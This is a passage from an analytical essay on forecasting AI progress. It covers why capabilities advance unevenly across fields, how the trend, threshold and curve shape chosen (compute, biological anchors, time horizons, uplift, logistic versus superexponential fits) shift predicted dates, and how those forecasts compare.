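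A better argument for the contingent view is that all of these studies use tasks that a language model can attempt on a computer. The studies are good evidence that such tasks have something in common, but they don't cover driving or nursing, the fields where a forecaster most needs to know whether the software trend applies. Even for the tasks covered, Epoch AI concedes that the scores would look nearly the same whichever view is correct. The scores would differ clearly only in a field that developers have neglected, so it matters what holds such fields back.

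### Results that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to judge which attempts succeeded. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this by comparing answers or running tests. AISI gives this as the reason models have reached expert level in those fields while lagging elsewhere. A business strategy is much harder to score because its results may take years to appear and may have had other causes, and so is a design that depends on taste.

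The timing of recent progress is consistent with this explanation. The three accelerations Epoch AI found all coincided with reasoning models, which developers train largely on checkable results. The contrast between coding and grading philosophical arguments in METR's recent tests also fits the explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models' abilities more uneven, though they offer this as a possibility to investigate.

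Automatically checkable answers are not enough to make a field advance quickly. A computer can draw any number of clock faces and label each with the correct time, yet the best models were still poor at reading clocks in March 2026. Mathematics and programming have other advantages, including plenty of written material and developers who care about them. To isolate the effect of checking, someone would have to put the same effort and the same amount of data into two kinds of task, only one of which has an automatic checker.

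### The amount of training data

If AI models learn mainly from examples, they should be weakest where examples are rare. People have published a lot of code, worked solutions and exam questions, but they have written down far less about how hard to grip a wet glass or how a nurse senses that a patient is getting worse.

Performance on both disguised planning problems and unfamiliar clocks depended on how close the task was to familiar examples. This suggests that extra data in one field may do little to improve performance in related fields.

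The evidence also suggests that developers can close gaps by collecting the missing data. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to doing this for everything, but in the contingent world, where each improvement has to be paid for separately, progress would stay broad only as long as investment kept growing. This evidence is indirect, since neither result compares fields that differ only in how much data they have.

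### Slow and expensive feedback

AI systems can practice software tasks much faster than physical ones. If a software test takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can run 8.6 million tests in a day. A robot that needs a minute for each attempt can make only 1,440, so matching the computers would take 6,000 robots, along with people to repair them and put the objects back.

The number of attempts a model needs matters as much as the time and money each one takes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience. A model that needs thousands of attempts to learn a task can get them in software, where each takes little time or money, but not in a field where each takes a week.

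Tesla's slow progress in driving fits this explanation, as does the fact that robots do better in simulation, where practice is cheap, than in real homes. But the disadvantage can shrink once a product is in use. Each driverless taxi trip, for example, gives the company experience it would otherwise have to pay for. Expensive feedback may therefore slow a field for years, but not permanently.

### What developers choose to work on

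Claude is the clearest example of a developer's priorities affecting its models' scores. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most generations of Claude have been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general level would predict. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, however, the gap in mathematics was less than one ECI point. A change of priorities would produce this pattern, but the scores can't show whether one occurred.

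Developers might also be targeting particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results with those on which none had. Models looked better on the first group by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, a difference that could be due to chance. Targeting individual benchmarks therefore seems to have little effect, at least by this loose definition of targeting, though focusing on a whole field could still matter a great deal.

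Developers pick fields with paying customers, but also fields where data is plentiful and results are easy to check, so the effect of their effort is hard to separate from the other causes of faster progress. If a field lags only because developers have not worked on it, it can catch up within a few model generations. If it still lags after they have tried to improve it, that is better evidence of a lasting obstacle.

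### Moravec's paradox

The oldest explanation is that some tasks take more computation than others. Hans Moravec observed that perception takes more computation than reasoning, which became known as Moravec's paradox, and he attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is more recent and feels hard because human brains are not well adapted to it, but it may be comparatively easy for a machine.

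Robots' limitations, models' errors in reading clocks, and misplaced clicks in early tests of computer use seem to support Moravec's paradox. But there are large exceptions. Models score near expert level on questions about diagrams and tables, and they lag in judging research proposals, a relatively recent human skill. The paradox is memorable partly because people remember the surprising cases, though plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

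The larger weakness of Moravec's paradox for forecasting is that it concerns how hard tasks are, not how fast AI improves at them. If perception needs a thousand times more computation than reasoning, AI would reach human level in perception later by the time it takes computation to double about ten times. That delay could be long, but it would be fixed, so the paradox alone can't explain a gap that keeps widening. Missing data may be another cause, since evolution left no written record of the skills it produced.

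### Test scores have no natural unit

All these explanations depend on some fields really advancing faster, which test scores alone can't show. In the example with two models, the same gain in capability looked more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, only because the two benchmarks spread their questions differently.

The ECI corrects for the slope, but it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Suppose that over a year the best score in one field rises from 50% to 60%, and in another from 89% to 99%, on benchmarks with the same slope. On this curve, the second field has gained about six times as much capability as the first, because the curve is nearly flat close to 100%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two fields have gained the same amount. The line fitted their data about as well as the curve (R²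 of 0.868 against 0.864), so the scores are no basis for choosing between the two answers.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale. Epoch AI treats equal gains in ECI as equally impressive, and when it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model line that gained ten points every year would show steady progress in ECI while its time horizon quadrupled annually.

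Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but they can't show which field is advancing faster. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which removes any lasting difference in speed between the fields. The indices can still show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that a family of models has suddenly improved at it.

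Time horizons are easier to compare across fields than percentage scores because an hour is the same length in every field, however a benchmark is designed. The difference between a doubling time of four months in software and one of 20 months in driving is therefore more meaningful than a difference between two percentages. But a doubling may not mean the same thing in both fields, since an hour of driving consists of many similar decisions, while an hour of programming may build on a choice made in the first minute. The re-analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian also suggested that doublings within a field are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

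Costs have similar advantages. Suppose the price of having AI translate a contract to a professional standard falls from $10 to $1 in a year, while the price of having a robot clean a kitchen falls from $200 to $100. The first price has fallen by 90% and the second by half, and neither figure depends on the choice of test. But someone has to judge whether the quality stayed the same, which is hardest in fields where results are difficult to check. Cheaper chips could also account for part of the fall, and there is no price to track until AI can do the job.

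### Whether slow fields keep pace

Horizons and costs can be used to test the two views against each other. If AI has a two-minute horizon in a field, and that horizon doubles every four months, as in software, it will reach 64 minutes after 20 months. If it doubles only once a year, it will reach about six minutes. This tenfold difference would be visible even if the estimates of how long the tasks take people were off by a factor of two.

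Computer use has already had a similar test, and it kept pace with software, as the deep view predicts. But leading developers report OSWorld results and have probably worked on computer use directly, so the contingent view can also explain the result. Slow progress in driving is evidence against the deep view, but this evidence is limited because the trend comes from one company's product.

A fairer test would use a field that developers have ignored. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which makes lasting gaps look more common than they are. Researchers could avoid this second problem by choosing the fields before seeing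 any scores and measuring all of them again a year or two later.

Slow progress in one field would not rule out a general ability altogether, because the same ability could improve some fields more slowly than others. If so, when software progress speeds up, the slow field should speed up proportionally. If software progress doubled its pace and the slow field did not speed up, a forecaster would have no grounds for using the software trend to predict that field, even after correcting for its slower rate.

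## How the predicted date depends on the trend chosen

Since the 1980s, long before anyone measured time horizons, forecasters have extended trends in the price of computing power, training compute, brain science, AI's performance on tasks, and its economic effects. They mostly agree about the past data, but their dates differ by decades because each trend needs its own threshold, and a threshold is much harder to check than a trend.

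### The price of computing power

The oldest method is to estimate when computers will be as powerful as the human brain. Hans Moravec used it in *Mind Children* (1988). He put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both dates rest on the same estimate of the brain and the same trend, so the 20-year gap comes only from the price of the computer. It isn't obvious which price matters. A laboratory might build a thinking machine with a $10 million supercomputer, but few employers could afford to replace workers at that price.

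In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second, ten times his earlier figure. He expected cheap machines with that much power in the 2020s.

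The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's second figure, a gap of 7.6 doublings, or more than 11 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. But Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, which offset his higher estimate for the brain. He predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by around 2023, in the same decade as Moravec's date and no later.

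Later research has not settled the threshold. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. The range spans about 13 doublings, which would take about 20 years at 18 months each.

By Moravec's estimate, computer hardware now roughly matches the brain's processing power. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 80 trillion operations per second. But the card alone has none of the brain's abilities. Kurzweil expected software to lag behind hardware, and he predicted human-level conversation for 2029. His hardware trend can't show how long that lag will be, because it measures the cost of running a mind, not the cost of creating one.

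### Training compute and biological anchors

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to train AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. That amount was her threshold, and her indicator was the training compute that a developer could afford. Nobody knew the threshold, so she took several reference points, or anchors, from biology.

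The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations. In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations, so that much computation was already affordable, at about $10 million. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about a third as much, and GPT-3 had not transformed the world. Cotra therefore gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. The highest anchor was all the computation nervous systems have performed during evolution, around 10^41 operations.

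For three more anchors, Cotra started from an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used experience from machine learning to estimate how much data it would need. The anchors differed in how long the model must act before it finds out whether it has done well. Cotra considered short waits of seconds to minutes, medium waits of up to several days, and long waits of up to years. If each wait is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more compute. For a sixth anchor, she assumed that the network would have about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, which led to roughly 10^33 operations.

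To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1% of American economic output. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. If algorithms take the full three years, these rates combine as follows:

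1.32 (cheaper hardware) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.26 (better algorithms) = 2.35 times per year

At that pace, a thousandfold difference between two anchors moves the predicted date by about eight years, and by more once spending has reached its limit. Very roughly, the short wait puts the date in the 2030s, the medium wait and the genome in the 2040s, the long wait after 2050, and evolution in the last quarter of the century. Cotra put the most weight on the medium wait (30%) and the short one (20%), and reserved 10% for the chance that every anchor was too low. Her median was around 2050.

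So a single report, using one trend, produced dates ranging from already past to the end of the century. The median depended on how much weight Cotra gave each anchor, which she could not have determined from data about chip prices.

### Where the anchors went wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that evolution and engineers build things so differently that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need. He raised the subject again in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion about whether Open Philanthropy had relied too heavily on a median of 30 years. One defender of Cotra's method replied that comparisons between natural and artificial machines had "kinda sorta" worked in the few cases where anyone could check. This participant admitted that the supporting evidence was small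 and fragile, and preferred the anchors mainly because the alternatives seemed worse.

That is a fair defence of using the anchors in 2020, when there was little else to go on, but it doesn't show that the forecast date was right. Even this defender thought the date was too late, mainly because the forecast left out how much AI would speed up research before becoming transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this effect in a later model. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040.

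A second error, which is easier to quantify, was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. Ho and colleagues, who built the capability index that Epoch AI uses, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls by a factor of roughly six each year. Suppose reaching a target requires a millionfold increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. At Cotra's rates, this would take 16 years. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year and her other two rates stayed the same, it would take less than six years.

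### Why a compute trend alone misleads

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since confirmed that forecasters miss a lot by watching only the size of training runs. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation these models took to train.

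Cotra's anchors are measured in operations at 2020 levels of efficiency, so training compute for later models has to be converted to the same units. Six years of sixfold annual gains multiply efficiency by about 47,000. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would then have needed nearly 5 × 10^30 with 2020 methods. At Cotra's own rate of improvement, the figure would be less than 10^27. Plotting only raw compute would place the Claude models of 2026 at most a hundred times above the human lifetime anchor, which is about 47,000 times too low if the sixfold estimate is right.

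Estimates of efficiency gains depend on what "efficiency" refers to. An earlier study with data up to 2023 found gains of about three times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures track the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, so they include gains by companies catching up to a level that another company reached first. These companies can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, neither of which helps the company in the lead. The higher figures are therefore a poor guide to when AI will first do something new.

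Compute looked like a better indicator of AI ability a few years ago. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the speed-up in METR's measurements, cites earlier work in which training compute and time horizons both grew by a factor of three to four each year. Time horizons then began to grow faster, but growth in compute spending did not speed up, so a forecaster who used compute as a proxy for ability would have missed the change.

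Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, which follows a first stage of training on text called pretraining. Companies measure pretraining by its loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan values this measure as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

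Loss can also speed up more than capability scores do. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while its models' capability scores have sped up much less. Researchers don't agree on why. A forecast that extends the loss curve would currently show a dramatic acceleration at OpenAI, compared with a modest one if it extended the capability scores.

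Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI is speeding up its own development, estimates that perhaps 60% to 80% of progress comes from algorithms, but notes that experiments also use compute. If developers stopped buying chips, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. A forecast that adds a sixfold gain to any compute trend, including a flat one, is therefore too optimistic.

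### Scanning and copying a brain

Engineers might copy a brain instead of using one as a yardstick. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, says this would require scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model of its cells, and running the model on a fast enough computer. The predicted date is when the last of these capabilities is expected to arrive.

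Sandberg and Bostrom could only fit a trend line to the third, computing power. They calculated when a $1 million computer would be able to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Modelling only the signals that neurons send each other takes about 10^18 operations per second, which they expected by 2019. Modelling the electrical behaviour within each cell takes 10^22, which they expected by 2033, and adding the cell's chemistry takes 10^25, which they expected by 2044. If every molecule matters, the computer needs 10^43 operations per second and the date is 2111. The experts they consulted mostly expected one of the first three levels to be enough.

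Scanning looks much slower. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly with about 139,000 in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled almost nine times in 38 years, or once every 4.3 years. At that rate, reaching the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take another 19 doublings, until around 2107. Two points make a very weak trend, and few laboratories tried to map a whole brain during most of that period, so a serious effort could go far faster. Still, a forecaster who extended only the price of computing would have predicted brain emulation in 2019, when there was no wiring map of a human brain to emulate.

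The middle step has no trend. Four decades after mapping the worm's neurons, researchers still can't reproduce all of its behaviour from the wiring diagram, and nobody has a way to measure how close they are.

### Performance on tasks

Performance trends don't rely on a comparison with the brain. They measure what AI can do, whatever mix of chips, algorithms and data produced it. Their main advantage over compute trends is that they reflect sudden improvements in methods.

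Two performance trends can still give different dates for the same threshold. METR's original seven-month trend reaches a working year, 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2031. Ho and colleagues instead extended the trend in their capability index, which had been rising by 0.55 units a year on its original scale, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate would bring the best models to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Their conversion counts all 168 hours in a week, so 17 weeks is more than a working year, and it comes almost three years before METR's original trend reaches that threshold.

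Choosing the threshold is again the harder problem. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters in California, used METR's horizon to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026, the group had come to think this method had huge weaknesses. Its members could not say which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

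Others doubt that the indicator tracks real work closely enough to be useful for forecasting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks there than the extrapolated horizons imply.

A panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute seems to expect the trend to slow. The panel answered in April and May 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2028, and members of the public said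 2037. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown starting in 2027, or they used the trend to answer one question and instinct to answer the other.

So far there is no sign of the slowdown. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the longest is now about four and a half to seven hours, already above what all three groups expected for the end of the year. The newer measurement uses different tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

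### Revenue, productivity and economic growth

Economic indicators come closest to the effects most people care about, but they also depend on much besides AI's abilities. Revenue, for example, depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company reserves for customers. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect from a company that had fully automated coding, but this threshold is a guess. If it were 100 times current revenue, revenue would reach it in two years at the recent growth rate of ten times a year, and in almost three at five times a year.

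The group's favourite indicator is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extend the uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, assumed an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20:

(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or 4.25 doublings, or 21 months

That gives May 2028. The starting value is the weak point of this estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030, but that figure comes from a METR experiment whose volunteers may have been those with the least to gain from AI. In a time horizon forecast, halving the starting value delays the date by one doubling time. Here, going from 2 to 1.04 delays it by more than four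 and a half doubling times, because subtracting 1 from each value turns a roughly twofold difference into a 25-fold one.

The group's forecasts from revenue, uplift and time horizon gave similar dates for automated coding, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached similar dates. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception that they disclosed, and they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

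Whether AI appears ahead of or behind schedule also depends on whether progress is measured by revenue or by uplift, meaning how much AI helps programmers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI progress by members of the group, included figures that others could check later. When the newsletter Second Thoughts looked at the group's own scoring, uplift had reached only 17% of the level in the scenario, while the revenue of leading AI companies had reached 80%. Revenue has since exceeded the scenario's level.

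Trends in adoption and productivity usually give later dates because businesses need time to reorganize. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and took another 20 years to reach half. Owners had to redesign their factories before they benefited from electricity. A forecast based on adoption can therefore correctly predict when offices will use AI but be decades late in predicting when AI will be capable of the work.

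The longest economic trend, which uses no data about AI, comes from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to estimates of the world's total output over the past 12,000 years. Growth has sped up so much over that period that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, with a median estimate of 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that growth might accelerate sharply again, though he did not think output could become infinite. He also pointed out that growth in recent decades had been slower than the curve implied.

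### The spread in late 2026

Some forecasts recently changed in response to a new kind of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had brought forward the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human ones without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

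These forecasters tried several trends for that one target, and the predicted dates differed by less than a year and a half. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

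The spread is small partly because most of these methods use data from Anthropic and because METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new dates. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI later published fuller data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones.

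The Anthropic data may also reflect a one-time improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then kept a steady pace. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor a year later. If Anthropic was only late to the same improvement, there is no growing feedback from AI to research to extrapolate, and the 2027 dates lose much of their support.

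The table puts these forecasts next to the older ones.

| Trend | Threshold | Date | Year made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing (Moravec) | 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 | 2030 | 1988 |
| Price of computing (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 | about 2023 | 2001 |
| Price of computing, for brain emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for $1 million | 2019 to 2044 | 2008 |
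| Affordable training compute (Cotra) | Weighted mix of biological anchors | about 2050 | 2020 |
| World economic output (Roodman) | Infinite output | 2047 | 2020 |
| Time horizon (Kwa and colleagues) | One working month, 50% success | mid-2029 | 2025 |
| Capability index (Ho and colleagues) | Horizon of 17 weeks around the clock | October 2028 | 2025 |
| Coding uplift (AI Futures Project) | Programmers 20 times as fast | about May 2028 | 2026 |
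| Research taste (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | July to September 2027 | 2026 |
| No single trend, panel's judgment (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | 2026 |

### Different trends or different targets?

Many of the dates in the table don't contradict each other, because they are for different events. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would reach a certain power, and Kwa and colleagues predicted when AI would reach a certain score on software tasks. All three predictions could be exactly right even if the transformation of the world that Cotra forecasts were still decades away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people mean when they talk about AI "timelines", from the automation of AI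 research to human extinction.

Most of the gap of 20 years or more between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project remains even when their targets are matched as nearly as possible. The panel's milestone sounds much harder to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, which needs to be good at only one profession. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks, a standard at least close to the panel's, and gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

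The two forecasts' conditions explain a little more of the gap between them. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, and removing that condition would make them later and widen the gap. The median superforecaster put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so the probability that it arrives by 2047 is only about 40%.

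The panel also answered about six months before METR's report. Lifland's shift from 2030 to 2027 suggests how far the report could move the forecast of someone who already took rapid progress seriously, but three years is a small part of the difference. The wording of the question may matter more. Sarma and colleagues note that in surveys of AI researchers, asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But they also find that people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions even when they accept the same definitions and look at the same data.

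The remaining disagreement is about whether progress in AI research speeds up further progress. Forecasters who predict 2027 extrapolate from measures of how well AI does AI research, and expect the rest of white-collar work to follow soon afterwards. A forecaster who expects each occupation to need its own data, tools and practice could accept all of those measurements and still put the panel's milestone decades later.

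## How the predicted date depends on the curve fitted

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development choose a curve that bends upward, and those who expect obstacles choose one that levels off. Both curves can fit the same measurements. Two people may therefore agree on the indicator, its latest value and the threshold, and still predict dates years apart.

### Four shapes

Most AI forecasts use one of four curve shapes. In the formulas below, S is the starting value, t is time in months and D is the time the first doubling takes.

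| Shape | Value after t months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | S × 2^(t/D) | Always D |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | L ÷ (1 + (L/S − 1) × 2^(−t/D)) | About D at first, then longer and longer |
| Trend with a break in month b | S × 2^(t/D) until b, then (value at b) × 2^((t − b)/E) | D before the break, E after it |
| Shrinking doublings | S × 2^n, where D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r) = t | D, then D × r, then D × r^2, and so on |

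In the logistic formula, L is a ceiling that the quantity approaches but never reaches. METR uses the same S-shape to relate success to task length, but here it describes growth over time. In the last formula, n is the number of doublings so far, and r is the time each doubling takes as a fraction of the time the previous one took. Forecasters call this growth superexponential, and on a logarithmic chart it bends upward until it is vertical.

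In the worked forecast for software, the horizon must double about 7.4 times to get from one hour in March 2025 to a working month of 167 hours. At a constant four months per doubling, this takes about 29.5 months and gives a date in late summer 2027. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the first seven take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 20.9 months, and the remaining fraction brings the total to about 21.6. The predicted date is then around the start of 2027, eight months earlier.

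Under the same assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by July 2028. It would reach about eight billion years after 46 doublings, shortly before that date, and the next doubling would take less than a day. These results are absurd, so the assumption can't hold indefinitely, and a forecaster who uses it has to decide when it stops applying.

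The measurements so far don't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 fits a constant doubling time of 4.2 months. It fits nearly as well if the first doubling takes five months and each later one is 10% shorter, which gives 29 hours on that date. The choice between these curves matters more for more distant thresholds. The curve with a constant doubling time reaches a working month in October 2027 and the other reaches it in June 2027, four months apart. They reach a working year of 2,000 hours a year apart, in January 2029 and January 2028 respectively.

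### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost the same as an exponential. When the exponential reaches 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only about 1% below it. The table starts all three curves at one hour, with a doubling time of four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
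| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 24 hours |
| 28 | 128 hours | 126 hours | 56 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 929 hours | 91 hours |

With a ceiling of 100 hours, the horizon never reaches a working month, but a ceiling can be detected only when the horizon is already close to it. After a year, the horizon is only 6% below the exponential, a difference too small to detect when the estimate for a single model can range from 5 to 66 hours. Even after 20 months, METR's 27 hours would lie between the curve with the low ceiling and the curve with none.

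### An S-curve that later models passed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where the number of hours added each month stops rising and starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

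The predicted date depends heavily on how the fit weighs errors. METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two matters equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold is an error of 18 seconds, so the latest few models largely determine the curve's shape. The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But only the logistic curve was fitted to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

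A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the prediction is easy to check. METR's estimates were about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. If the curve's inflection point in June was between those values, its ceiling was between two and about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve on its own, but 27 hours in November 2026 is about six times the top of that range.

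For a while, the 80% horizon looked more like a plateau. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about the same as older models. By spring 2026, the best was an hour and a half, more than three times as long.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for its basic abilities and one for its reasoning. Basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning was predicted to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The doubling time of such a product starts to lengthen before the last inflection point. Five months after the June date, however, METR reported that the recent doubling time had shortened to 3.6 months.

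Ge and colleagues' more general argument still holds, although the dates they predicted were wrong. They prove that the product of a series of S-curves can look exponential while new curves keep starting, and that it levels off once the last curve does. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that breakthroughs will continue at their usual pace. The researchers say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

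### Testing whether progress has sped up

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared curves on data not used to fit them. Its April 2026 test covered four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2.

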